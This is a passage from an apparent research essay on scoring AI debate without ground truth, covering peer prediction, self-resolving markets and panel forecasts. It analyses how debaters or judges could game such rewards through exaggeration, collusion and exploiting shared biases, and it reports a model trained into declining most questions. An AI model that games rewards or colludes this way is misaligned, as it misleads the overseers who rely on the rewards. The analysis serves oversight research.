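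The trainer could instead have debaters state a probability for each claim and charge them according to how far it was from the truth. If c is the stated probability and o is the auditor's verdict (1 for true, 0 for false), the deduction for an audited claim would be:

deduction = K × (c − o)²

This penalty is the Brier score multiplied by a constant, K. A debater loses K for a false claim stated with certainty, but only 0.36K for one stated at 60 per cent confidence.

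Debaters would still exaggerate somewhat, because confident claims move the judge further. Suppose that stating a claim at probability c gains the debater g × c, that the debater's real belief is r, and that the auditor makes no mistakes. The debater then does best by stating

c = r + g / (2 × a × K)

When g is 0.2 and 5 per cent of claims are audited, debaters overstate their confidence by up to 40 percentage points if K is 5, and by up to 10 if K is 20.

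But a large K can also teach debaters to withhold honest claims. With K at 20, an honest claim made at 50 per cent confidence loses the debater an average of 0.25 and gains only 0.1, so the debater would leave it out even if the judge ought to hear it. One method that Amatya and colleagues tested has a similar incentive. It gives a model 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering scores better than declining only if the model is more than two-thirds sure. The released version of that model declined most of the questions in one test, and some of the researchers' own training runs ended with the model refusing to answer.

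To avoid this, the trainer could ask the judge how likely each sampled claim is before the judge hears the debate. Debaters would then earn the improvement on that estimate, K × [(j − o)² − (c − o)²], where j is the judge's probability. An honest debater never expects to lose under this formula, and obvious truths earn nothing because the judge already believes them. The formula works like the forecast-score reward, but uses the auditor's verdict on each claim instead of the outcome of the whole proposition. Debaters could still earn rewards by reciting obscure, irrelevant facts, so the auditor would have to check claims for relevance as well as truth.

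## Substitutes for an outcome when nothing resolves

In a debate about whether the First World War would have broken out without the assassination in Sarajevo, an auditor can check the dates and troop numbers but not the answer. No outcome will show how accurate the judge's forecast was, so a trainer who wants to reward debaters for its accuracy has to compare it with something else.

When a question never resolves, the usual substitute for its outcome is other people's reports. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that score a report against other reports instead of against the truth. In a debate, the trainer would score the judge using a reference judge's probability in place of the missing outcome.

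The simplest rule pays two people when their answers match. Lehmann (2025) reviews more than 25 payment rules in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, and illustrates this one's weakness with a game in which two players label the same picture. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Both players earn most by giving the obvious answer and withholding any special knowledge. More elaborate rules are meant to reward players for reporting what they know.

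### Predicting other forecasters

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, recruit people with strong forecasting records, split them into two teams that can't communicate, and ask each person to predict the other team's median forecast:

pay = A − B × (own forecast − other team's median)²

A and B are constants. Forecasters benefit from being honest if they think the other team will work hard and get close to the truth, because their own best estimate is then also their best guess at the other team's median.

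People rewarded for agreeing with each other can earn as much by agreeing lazily as by working carefully. Suppose three people estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could settle on zero without doing any work, on 100 million after a quick search, or on 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, anyone who changes their answer alone loses the prize. Karger and colleagues show that 500 million is the only stable answer if everyone knows that at least one of the three always does the serious modelling, and expects anyone who does it to reach the same answer. That last condition is less likely to hold for contested propositions, because informed people disagree about them even after careful work.

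Forecasters also have a reason to ignore anything the other team doesn't know, such as an article that nobody has translated. The proposed remedy is large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding the article, there is a 0.5 per cent chance that all of them miss it.

Karger and colleagues tested the idea in June 2021 with 1,284 online participants, who forecast ten quantities about four weeks ahead, including Covid-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. They told the control group of 433 people that prizes would be drawn at random. Another 423 people competed to be closest to the actual outcomes, and 428 competed to be closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The table gives each group's median error on a scale where the control group's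 mean is zero and lower is better.

| Group | Error of central forecasts | Error across the full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Random prizes | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prizes for matching outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prizes for matching the panel | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| 17 superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Both rewarded groups clearly beat the control group, and their central forecasts were about equally accurate. When participants also had to say how high or low each quantity might go, those paid for matching outcomes did slightly better, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.03).

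Lehmann points out that this isn't quite the rule the researchers proposed. The participants were predicting a separate group of experts, and may have assumed that the experts' forecasts were close to the truth. The experiment doesn't show what happens when two groups of equals predict each other.

The second study did have two teams predict each other's forecasts. In the summer of 2020, the teams, each made up of a dozen strong forecasters, spent two weeks estimating American deaths from Covid-19 as things stood and under 13 policies or combinations of policies. They had to assume that each policy took effect immediately, so that their forecasts wouldn't reflect the conditions in which governments usually impose it.

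The teams ranked the policies by lives saved in 2020 in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. They expected the largest benefit, more than 40,000 lives, from combining a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order.

Similar rankings don't show that the teams were right. Their forecasts of total deaths, which did resolve, were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, but the country reported almost 379,000. For 2021 it was about 110,000, but the country had reported almost 317,000 by the end of September. Later research supported the forecasters' view that banning gatherings of more than 50 people did little, but several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had rated the best single policy. Two teams that read the same epidemiological models can make the same mistake, and the rule rewards both for it.

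Of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey afterwards, seven admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief. They said the difference averaged only 15 per cent.

### A market that settles itself

A reference forecaster who knows much more than the people being scored is a better substitute for the truth. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, build this into a market. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast and state a new probability. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows in advance who will be last. The last forecast, r, then replaces the outcome. Someone who moved the probability from p₀ to p₁ receives

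pay = r × log₂(p₁ / p₀) + (1 − r) × log₂((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀))

When a claim never resolves, a market can give forecasters the score they would get on average under Hanson's rule if the claim had probability r of being true, where r is a reference forecaster's probability. This is a cross-entropy score, meaning a log score averaged over the reference forecaster's probabilities. If the last forecast is the reference, a forecaster who moves the market from 50 to 80 per cent gains 0.48 bits when the last forecast is 90 per cent, gains 0.08 when it is 70, and loses 0.32 when it is 50.

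The last few forecasters receive a flat fee, because the final one knows too little that they don't. An example shows why the extra knowledge matters. Suppose a claim starts at 50 per cent and each piece of evidence points the right way 80 per cent of the time. A forecaster whose evidence favours the claim believes it is 80 per cent likely. If the reference forecaster hasn't seen that person's report, this is the forecast the person should expect from them:

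| Independent pieces of evidence the reference forecaster has | Expected reference forecast |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61% |
| 3 | 70% |
| 10 | 78% |

A forecaster who believes the answer is 80 per cent scores highest by reporting 61 per cent if the reference forecaster has one piece of evidence, which hides most of what they know. If the reference forecaster has ten pieces, it is usually close to the truth, and honestly reporting 80 per cent is nearly the best option.

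In the market, the last forecaster sees the earlier reports, so earlier forecasters may be tempted to exaggerate. A forecaster who moves the market from 50 to 90 per cent earns 0.53 bits if the last forecast is also 90, but one who moves it from 50 to 60 earns only 0.03 if the last forecast is also 60. However, each later forecaster brings new evidence, which reduces the influence of any one report. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that with enough later forecasters, honest reporting is a strict equilibrium, meaning that anyone who alone departs from it expects to earn less. If everyone repeats the same number, nobody moves the market or earns more than the flat fee.

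The proof assumes that the forecasters are rational, start from the same beliefs and know this about one another. Their pieces of evidence must also be independent once the truth is fixed, so that two forecasters who read the same newspaper report don't count it twice. Disputes often violate both conditions. Two economists may read the same payroll study and still disagree because they started with different views of how employers behave.

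Srinivasan and colleagues offer a proof but no experiment, and they call empirical tests the most important next step. To adapt the market to debate, a trainer could use a chain of judges. Each would see the previous judge's probability and hear a new debate based on fresh documents, and the last would serve as the reference judge. The judges should be different models, since copies would probably share mistakes. The researchers also suggest putting trusted people at the end of the chain, which would suit a trainer who can afford a few careful human judges but not thousands.

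### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

The economist Dražen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004 for questions whose answers nobody else can verify, such as what a person really thinks. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. The payment has two parts:

answer score = log₂(actual share giving this answer / average predicted share)

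prediction score = sum over all answers of: actual share × log₂(own predicted share / actual share)

The answer score is positive for an answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted, and the average it uses is a geometric mean. The prediction score is highest, at zero, for someone who predicts the shares exactly. The designer chooses how much weight the prediction score gets.

Honest answers score higher because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Suppose economists who believe that minimum wages cost jobs expect 60 per cent of their colleagues to agree, while other economists expect only 40 per cent to believe it. If the split is 60–40, as an economist who believes it expects, the average prediction for "costs jobs" is 51 per cent, so an honest answer from that economist scores log₂(0.60 / 0.51) = 0.23. The other answer scores −0.23,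 because it is less common than people predicted.

The argument requires that people start with the same beliefs and that those who hold the same opinion draw the same conclusions from it. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) note in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that Prelec's version also needs infinitely many people for its guarantee, though later versions work with as few as three.

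Even then, the guarantee is only that people will say what they think. An economist who is sincerely mistaken can score as well as one who is right. In a debate, several judges could hear the same speeches, give their verdicts and predict each other's verdicts. The trainer would learn whether the judges were sincere, but not whether the debaters had misled them all.

There is little experimental evidence on these rules. Karger and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which Prelec's method made online survey answers more honest. For peer prediction more generally, Gao and colleagues count three experiments in which people reported truthfully and one in which they colluded on uninformative answers. Lehmann calls the evidence "limited and generally weak" and doesn't yet recommend the rules for practical use, largely because participants struggle to understand them. A model in training doesn't have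 to understand the formula because it learns from the rewards, but this also means it can find a flaw that a confused survey participant would miss.

### Peer prediction for language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to written answers. Several models answer the same question. A separate model, the expert, estimates the probability of another model's answer before and after reading the answer to be scored:

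score = log₂ P(other answer, given this answer) − log₂ P(other answer)

An answer scores 2 bits if reading it makes the expert consider another answer four times as probable. Its final score combines the results for all the other answers. The idea is that a well-informed answer helps the expert predict both what other informed models will write and where weaker ones will go wrong, while a poorly informed answer helps less in predicting a better one.

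One theorem shows that if all the models share the same starting beliefs, honest answers are an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher reward. The other theorem doesn't assume shared beliefs, but it requires a large and varied pool of answering models and experts, and its guarantee is only approximate.

The researchers tested the method on 37,079 questions from 85 subjects. They first trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then scored 120,000 pairs of answers by peer prediction and trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters and the training never used the answer key. Asking a model with 7 billion parameters to grade the answers directly worked less well.

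The results are much weaker in the subjects closest to contested propositions. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy in a subject was 0.82 for biology and 0.80 for mathematics, but 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. The method was also worse at penalising deception outside the sciences. Qiu and colleagues suspect this is because models' starting beliefs differ more there.

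The choice of expert also matters. For individual answers, the correlation between score and correctness was 0.19 with an expert of half a billion parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion, so wrong answers tended to score higher with the larger expert. The researchers recommend testing candidate experts on questions with known answers to choose one. A trainer therefore still needs some known answers, and has to assume that the best expert on those questions is also good on questions without them.

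The theorems cover a model that deceives alone but not models that collude. In one test with four copies of Llama, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least two of the copies were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, a copy gained on average by switching to honesty, even when most of the others were deceptive. Qiu and colleagues leave guarantees against collusion to future work.

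### Consistency between related forecasts

A trainer can also compare a judge's forecasts with one another. Suppose a judge gives 70 per cent to the claim that a wage rise reduced employment and 50 per cent to the claim that it didn't. The two should add up to 100. If the judge had said 60 and 40, their combined Brier score would have been 0.02 better whichever claim was true. The trainer can therefore charge the judge for the avoidable error without knowing the answer:

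penalty = (p + p′ − 1)² / 2

Here p and p′ are the probabilities for the claim and its opposite. Similar checks work for claims that overlap. For example, a judge shouldn't give a 4 per cent fall in restaurant hours a higher probability than a fall of at least 2 per cent.

Checks can also connect a claim that never resolves to one that does. A judge's probability for the broad claim about wages and jobs should equal

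P(study finds losses) × P(claim, if it does) + P(study finds none) × P(claim, if it doesn't)

If a judge thinks the study has a 70 per cent chance of finding job losses, and would give the broad claim an 80 per cent chance if it finds them and 20 per cent if it doesn't, the judge should now give the broad claim 62 per cent. A judge who says 40 has made a mistake somewhere. The study's result will eventually show whether 70 per cent was a good forecast, but not whether 80 and 20 were the right estimates to move to, which is what economists dispute.

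These checks don't depend on anyone else's honesty, but they also don't reward the judge for reporting honestly. A judge who believes a claim is 80 per cent likely can report 30 per cent for it and 70 per cent for its opposite without penalty.

Qiu and colleagues included a consistency-based score in their comparison. Its correlation with the correctness of individual answers ranged from −0.02 to 0.15 across six judge sizes, while direct grading by the largest judge reached 0.24. These results give weak support for using consistency as a debater's main reward, but consistency is more useful for spotting unreliable verdicts. For example, a trainer could discard a debate if the judge's forecast changed when the debaters swapped speaking order.

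### From the reporter to the debater

Most of these rules reward the person who reports a probability or an answer, and the proofs address whether someone with a given set of evidence can gain by misreporting what they believe. In a debate, the judge makes the report, while the debaters choose the evidence that shapes the judge's beliefs. A rule that gives the judge a reason to be honest may therefore not give the debaters one.

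Extending the method from judges to debaters is easiest to justify when the debater can't influence the reference judge and the reference judge knows far more than the debater. A debater who thinks a claim is 60 per cent likely then expects the reference judge's probability to average about 60 per cent, and does best by bringing the debate's own judge to 60 per cent. This is the forecast-score reward with the reference judge's probability in place of the outcome, and it can reward exaggerated arguments for the same reason.

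The calculation fails if the same debaters, or copies of them, address both judges. The judges then hear the same selection of evidence, so the reference judge isn't an independent check on the other, and the debaters can earn the reward by making both judges agree on something false. To reduce this risk, the trainer would need to give the reference judge different debaters and separately gathered documents.

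Lehmann identifies another gap, which is that the theory assumes people care only about their pay, not about what anyone does with their answers. A political adviser who wants a particular policy has an extra reason to mislead and needs a different kind of contract. A debater who receives even a small reward for winning is in the same position.

The rule for language models comes closest to covering debaters, because it rewards a model for how its text changes the expert's probabilities. But the expert is predicting what another model wrote rather than deciding whether a claim is true. The setting also has no opponent, so a proof for debate would still have to account for one.

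### What a few real checks are worth

A trainer who can check some claims may not need peer prediction. Gao and colleagues studied students who grade one another's essays while teaching assistants regrade a random few. They compared two rewards for students whose grading isn't checked, a fixed one and a peer-prediction one based on their classmates' grades. They proved that the peer-prediction reward can increase the number of checks needed, even though it uses more information.

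This is because students can agree without reading the essays, for example by all grading on length or all giving the more common grade. In the earlier peer-grading example, studying raised a student's chance of matching the assistant by 24 percentage points and took effort worth 0.06. When unchecked grades earned a fixed reward, the assistant had to check a quarter of the grades.

Now suppose that unchecked students instead earn 1 for matching a classmate, and the whole class gives the more common grade. Lazy students always match. A student who studies matches the class only 56 per cent of the time, say, and so loses 0.44 on average whenever nobody checks. If a is the share of grades checked, studying pays only if

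0.24 × a > 0.44 × (1 − a) + 0.06

The assistant would have to check about 74 per cent of the grades to break up the lazy agreement. Making an honest class better off than a lazy one is less demanding, but it still requires checking 65 per cent of the grades if two students who study match 72 per cent of the time.

Gao and colleagues prove the same ordering for all the general-purpose peer-prediction rules they knew of, under conditions they consider natural. They also show that no such rule can guarantee that honesty is the equilibrium with the highest reward, because it can't distinguish raters who agree after judging an essay carefully from raters who agree by judging only its length.

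Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) set out in *Spot Check Equivalence* to "refute, or at least qualify" that conclusion. They measure a peer-prediction rule by the share of tasks that someone would have to check to motivate workers equally well. In their simulations, 50 workers labelled 500 items and earned more the higher they ranked. The workers' error rates came from a real crowdsourcing job. At a moderate level of effort, rewarding matching labels motivated workers better than checking 60 per cent of the items. Several more sophisticated rules did slightly worse than checking 50 per cent.

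Xu and colleagues assume that workers honestly report what they see, choose only how hard to work, and all start out making the same effort. Peer prediction can then detect when one worker slackens. Gao and colleagues ask what it takes to stop the whole group from slackening together. That question seems more relevant to model training, where one update changes every copy of a debater or judge at once.

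In reinforcement learning, a model learns from differences between rewards, so it learns nothing from a debate that always earns the same fixed reward. The simple scheme therefore amounts to training only on the claims that someone checks. What the debaters learn from those claims could carry over to unchecked ones, as long as they can't tell which claims will be checked. Lehmann gives a similar example, in which people forecast whether ten studies will replicate. The designer can get honest forecasts for all ten if there is a chance that someone will repeat at least one of the studies.

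Random checking suits claims that somebody could verify with enough time or money. It doesn't work for the Sarajevo example, because a debater may recognise that nobody can check the claim, and then the prospect of a random check won't deter it from misleading the judge.

### Forecasting a later panel

Another substitute is the conclusion of a panel that meets later and knows more. For Sarajevo, the judge could forecast what a group of historians will conclude in five years, after studying newly opened archives. As with a panel that reports today, the penalty would be the squared gap between the judge's probability and the panel's average.

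A judge does best by reporting honestly if the panel will know everything the judge knows and more, and will weigh it well. Honest evidence doesn't shift a rational person's belief on average, so in that case a judge who is 70 per cent confident should expect the panel's estimate to average 70 per cent.

The trainer should score judges against the panel's probability, not its vote. If the archives contain nothing new and every historian on the panel ends up 60 per cent sure that the war would have happened anyway, all of them would vote yes. A judge who foresaw this would score best by forecasting near-certainty, although the evidence supports only 60 per cent.

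The reward measures opinion rather than truth if debaters can predict the panel's mistakes. Suppose a debater thinks the right probability is 70 per cent. If the panel is equally likely to be 15 points too high or too low, the debater still does best by leaving the judge at 70, because the panel's errors add an average of 0.0225 to the penalty wherever the judge ends up. But if the historians on the panel are known to favour the other side, and the debater expects them to say 55, the highest-scoring forecast is 55, and the debater learns the profession's prejudices.

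The 2021 experiment by Karger and colleagues is better evidence for panels than for teams of equals, because its participants were predicting the answers of a group of experts. The participants also became more accurate about real events, but the experts were superforecasters who had already proved their skill on similar questions. On a contested proposition, people may disagree about who belongs on the panel, and each side may regard the other's experts as biased.

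A trainer can test a panel on questions with known answers. For the minimum wage, panels could estimate the effects of several past wage rises using only the evidence available beforehand, and the trainer could compare their estimates with the careful studies that came later. If the panels consistently erred in one direction, the trainer could correct for it. Historians can't take an equivalent test on wars that didn't happen, but the trainer could at least recruit panels with different backgrounds and see whether they agree.

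A later panel asked whether a country should accept slower growth for the sake of equality may know more about the costs and have heard more of the arguments. If there are moral facts, the panel's conclusion might be evidence of them, but nobody has a set of known correct answers to check how good that evidence is. If there are no moral facts, the judge is predicting what a particular group of people will come to value, and the answer depends largely on which group is chosen.

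## Whether the reward can be gamed without an outcome, and how to test it

When no outcome is available, most substitute scoring methods reward judges' reports for agreeing with one another, but reports can agree and still be false. How far debaters can exploit this depends on what the judges know apart from the debate. A trainer can measure this risk on questions with known answers before relying on the reward for questions without them.

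### Where an incentive for truth has to come from

When no outcome arrives, a debater's pay can depend only on the transcript of the debate and on the reports that judges, panels or other models make. For a given transcript t, the debater expects to earn

expected pay = sum over all possible reports r of: pay(t, r) × P(r | t, whether the claim is true)

If the reporters' evidence would look the same whether the claim is true or false, the probabilities in this formula, and therefore the sum, are the same in both cases. The same speech then earns the most either way, so a debater who knows that the claim is false has no reason to say so. Changing the payment rule can't help, because the rule only sets pay(t, r). Any incentive for truth has to come from what the reporters know independently of the debaters.

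A reference judge with little independent knowledge gives debaters only a weak incentive to make their own judge accurate. Suppose two debaters move their judge from 50 to 80 per cent, and the trainer scores the change against the reference judge's probability instead of an outcome. The reference judge hasn't heard the debate, starts at 50 per cent and has one piece of evidence.

| How often the reference judge's evidence points the right way | Average reference probability if the claim is true | Average if it is false | Extra pay when the claim is true (bits) |
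|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 52% | 48% | 0.08 |
| 80% | 68% | 32% | 0.72 |
| 90% | 82% | 18% | 1.28 |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 2.00 |

The bottom row is the same as scoring against the real outcome. When the evidence is right 60 per cent of the time, the incentive is a twenty-fifth of that size, and small habits of the reference judge could easily outweigh it.

*Water from Two Rocks* (2018) proves a related result for two forecasters who are scored against each other. If both are honest and their evidence is independent given the truth, each one's expected reward equals the mutual information between their evidence, which measures how much one forecaster's evidence reveals about the other's. For a claim with a prior probability of 50 per cent, the expected reward is 0.10 bits if each forecaster's evidence is right 80 per cent of the time, and about 0.001 bits if it is right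 60 per cent.

The argument compares the same speech in both cases, but some speeches are possible only when the claim is true. Nobody can write a valid proof of a false statement, so a judge who can check every step needs no other evidence. This helps explain why Kenton and colleagues could train on mathematics without using the answers. Contested propositions rarely have proofs, and a skilled debater can write a fluent speech on either side of the Sarajevo question.

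### Two judges who heard the same debate

The easiest substitute to set up is also the easiest to game. Two judges hear the same debate, one states a probability p and the other states r, and the debaters share a reward that rises as this loss falls:

loss = −[r × log₂ p + (1 − r) × log₂(1 − p)]

If both judges start at 50 per cent, the loss is 1 bit. The table shows how this loss changes when the debaters move both judges together, and compares it with the real log loss when the evidence supports 60 per cent.

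| Both judges' probability | Loss against each other (bits) | Expected loss against the outcome (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.72 | 1.12 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 2.67 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 3.99 |

The middle column is the same whether the claim is true or false. Debaters get the highest reward by making both judges certain, in either direction, and an opponent who raises a fair doubt lowers both sides' reward. Scoring by the squared gap between the judges' probabilities would remove this incentive, but two judges who both say 99 per cent would still get a perfect score.

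Lehmann notes that rewards for matching answers bring out common knowledge at best. What these two judges have in common is the debate, which the debaters control.

If the reward also applies to the judges, they can game it by all giving the more common answer. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) notes that students grading their peers each collect the maximum payment if they all give the more common grade. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) describes a laboratory experiment in which people told the truth more often for a fixed payment than for a peer-prediction payment.

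If every judge inverts their answers, reporting 20 per cent when they believe 80 and 80 when they believe 20, their reports match as well as honest ones would. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) describes a more elaborate rule that penalises two people who give the same answer but make different predictions about others. This rule has the same problem because people who consistently swap the names of the answers get the same perfect consistency score as people who tell the truth.

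Judges who invert all their answers would get nearly every question with a known answer wrong, so a few such questions would expose them. This test would miss judges who answer factual questions honestly and invert only their answers about politics. Complete inversion seems unlikely in a model that starts out honest. A shared tendency to overrate confident speeches is more likely, and can also raise agreement.

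*Peer Truth Serum* (2017) describes another problem, which affects rules that ask people only what they observed when those people start with different beliefs. Suppose one economist thinks job losses are 80 per cent likely and reads a study that divides the odds by 4, while another starts at 20 per cent and reads a study that multiplies them by 4. Both end at 50 per cent. If they also expect the same reports from everyone else, they expect the same pay for any given answer. But the first economist's honest answer is "the study found no job losses" and the second's is "the study found job losses", so no rule of this kind can make honesty strictly better for both.

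### What happens when models train on agreement

Researchers have already trained language models by having them answer a question several times and rewarding each answer that matches the most common one. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that under this reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

Training like this can raise average accuracy while reducing accuracy on the hardest questions to zero. Suppose a model gives its favourite answer 60 per cent of the time on each of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the favourite is right on 700 of them. As the model learns to always give its favourite, its overall accuracy rises from 54 to 70 per cent, but its accuracy on the other 300 questions falls from 40 per cent to zero. Contested propositions may include many questions where the popular answer is wrong, and nobody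 would have an answer key to identify them.

The result can be worse than a model settling on its most common answer to each problem. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), the model improved at first, but then its accuracy on new problems collapsed while the reward for agreement suddenly rose. A trainer watching only the reward would have missed that the model was now writing what looked like random text, followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem.

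Agreement can still be a useful reward when the model already knows a lot. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models separately with very few examples, with wrong labels, and with rewards based on the models' own outputs. Qwen models improved on new mathematics and science problems under all three conditions. Llama models did not, and neither did Qwen models on graph puzzles, which are rare in their earlier training data. Further training on mathematical text and worked reasoning enabled a small Llama model to improve under all three conditions.

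These results fit the central argument because the useful information came from what the models had learned earlier. Rahman and colleagues also found that, when trained on only eight examples, the Llama models approached their maximum reward much sooner than the Qwen models but gained less on new problems. A substitute reward that reaches its maximum almost immediately is therefore a warning sign.

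The kind of error matters as well as the number. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) studies whether the errors of a majority-vote reward have a shared component across a batch of questions. If judges make unrelated mistakes on 1,000 debates, many will cancel out in training, but if they all favour longer speeches, training on every debate pushes the debaters to write more. According to the paper, researchers have not settled when training without labels works.

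### Whether people learn whom to trust

Judges might learn from experience which debaters mislead them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. In the first four conversations, the assistant either always argued for the right answer or always argued for the wrong one. Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation and others never did.

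In the largest AI experiment, with 420 students, the fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 per cent on average). The assistant then argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how often students who talked with the assistant adopted that answer.

| Assistant's earlier record | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
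| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

A bad record made students much more careful when there was feedback. Without feedback, the assistant with the bad record was at least as persuasive as the one with the good record, though the ten-point difference between them could be due to chance. Trust tended to start high and fall only when students saw evidence of mistakes.

The students' own knowledge gave them some protection. In two earlier experiments, the first conversation was about questions the students felt sure about, and an assistant that disagreed with them persuaded them 84 per cent of the time when it was right and 57 per cent when it was wrong. In the last conversation, which was about the questions they felt least sure about, being right gave the assistant no detectable advantage.

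The experiment involved undergraduates and conversations of at most five minutes, with no opposing debater, so it may exaggerate how easily a practised judge would be fooled. But Jones and colleagues point out that feedback never arrives for some historical and political disputes. A human judge could hear hundreds of debates about them without learning which debaters deserve trust.

### Reference judges who heard something else

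Using a reference judge with separate documents and different debaters avoids the simple two-judge failure, because the debaters no longer control everything the two judges have in common. But the debaters can still exploit a bias that both judges already had.

In their October 2026 comparison of human and AI judges, Carro and colleagues tested what happens when judges start with a shared false belief. They instructed some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a mistaken general view, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed, and others to hold the correct view. The judges then heard debates about more specific claims on the same topic. In groups of three, judges with the correct view became more accurate after the debate, rising from 91.2 to 97.1 per cent, while those with the mistaken view fell from 10.9 to 3.9 per cent.

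A reward for agreement would have gone up in both cases. If two judges with the mistaken view made their errors independently, they would agree about 81 per cent of the time before the debate and 93 per cent after. The instruction makes this case artificial, because the models may partly have been playing a role. But judges can also pick up a shared bias from ordinary training, and then nobody knows it is there.

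Discussion among the judges made matters worse when they were copies of one model. Judges in the minority often gave in. In groups of seven, 16.5 per cent of minority judges who were right switched to a wrong answer, while only 8.6 per cent of those who were wrong switched to the right one. Forcing groups of three to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent.

Groups made up of different models did better. In groups of seven, 11.1 per cent of minority judges who had the right answer gave it up, and 27.8 per cent of those who had a wrong answer switched to the right one. Discussion raised the accuracy of these groups from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. Carro and colleagues also gave each model a different demographic persona, so the variety of models may not fully explain the better results. A trainer could reasonably use several models as reference judges and collect each one's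 probabilities before it sees the others'.

It is hard even to say what would count as independent evidence for a moral claim. Two judges who read different philosophers may agree because both have noticed a moral truth, or only because they grew up in the same culture or were trained on data from the same websites. Conceptual claims are similarly difficult, since two judges who agree that a policy "harmed" workers may just use the word in the same way.

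### Audits and opponents

An audit brings in evidence from outside the debate. For example, an auditor can check a debater's figure against a payroll table and, if the check is accurate, reward the debater for getting that figure right. The audit deters debaters from giving some speeches, but they can still choose among the speeches that pass.

In a debate about whether the First World War would have happened without the assassination in Sarajevo, both sides can pass an audit by citing accurate dates, quotations and troop numbers that would be the same whichever side is right. If the trainer still rewards agreement between two judges, the debaters will look for the accurate facts that make both judges most certain. For moral claims, an audit can remove a false premise about how much a policy reduces growth, but it can't determine how much growth is worth giving up for equality. For conceptual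 claims, it can check how dictionaries, courts or scientists use a word, but the disagreement may be about how they should use it.

An opponent can help even without an outside source, by showing the judge where a speech goes wrong. This works only if false arguments are easier to rebut convincingly than true ones. Suppose a debater earns 1 point for an argument and loses 2 if the opponent convincingly rebuts it:

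| Chance of a convincing rebuttal | Average pay for a true argument | Average pay for a false argument |
|---|---|---|
| 20% if true, 70% if false | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| 40% either way | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A larger penalty wouldn't help in the second row, because it would lower the reward for both kinds of argument equally. Irving and colleagues claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which would mean that real debates resemble the first row. The experiments with hidden stories and mathematics support this in cases where the judge could check quotations or working.

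The opponent also needs a reason to object. If both debaters share a reward for agreement between judges, the opponent has a reason to keep quiet. A trainer would therefore have to reward it for winning instead, and accept the exaggeration that a belief-change reward encourages.

On moral questions, an opponent can expose a contradiction or describe a case in which a principle has a result the judge finds unacceptable. But the other debater can often describe a case in which the rival principle has an equally uncomfortable result. If the judge's intuitions are wrong, the rebuttal that agrees with them may still be more persuasive. On conceptual questions, an opponent can show that the judge has been using a word in two senses, which is valuable even if there is no fact about which sense is correct.

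### Mixing in questions that resolve

A trainer could mix contested propositions with questions that will resolve, without telling the debaters which are which. Debaters would then have to argue as though any of them might resolve. How well this works depends on how the trainer rewards debates about those that don't.

Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 60 per cent and the debaters can move two judges to any probability. The debaters earn the log score against the outcome when a question resolves, and the two-judge agreement reward when it doesn't.

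| Share of questions that resolve | Probability that maximises expected pay |
|---|---|
| 10% | 99% |
| 50% | 82% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 100% | 60% |

Even when half the questions resolve, debaters do best by exaggerating considerably. If debaters instead receive a fixed reward for unresolved questions, the best probability is 60 per cent, however few questions resolve. Using a flawed substitute for the outcome can therefore be worse than using none.

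Debaters must also be unable to tell which questions will resolve. A trainer can test this by asking the debater model to guess. If it is right 95 per cent of the time, it can learn to argue honestly on the questions it expects to resolve and exploit the substitute on the rest. Rewriting the questions in a common style might hide which of two economic forecasts will resolve, but it would not make a claim about what a country ought to do look like a forecast. So even when both kinds of question are mixed in training, honest argument about moral and most conceptual claims depends on habits the debater carries over from other questions.

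### Comparing the pay for truth and falsehood

Before spending money on training, a trainer can check whether a reward favours true arguments at all. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose a measure called the agent score difference. They take a question with a known answer and have the same model argue for the true answer in one run and for the false answer in another. The measure is

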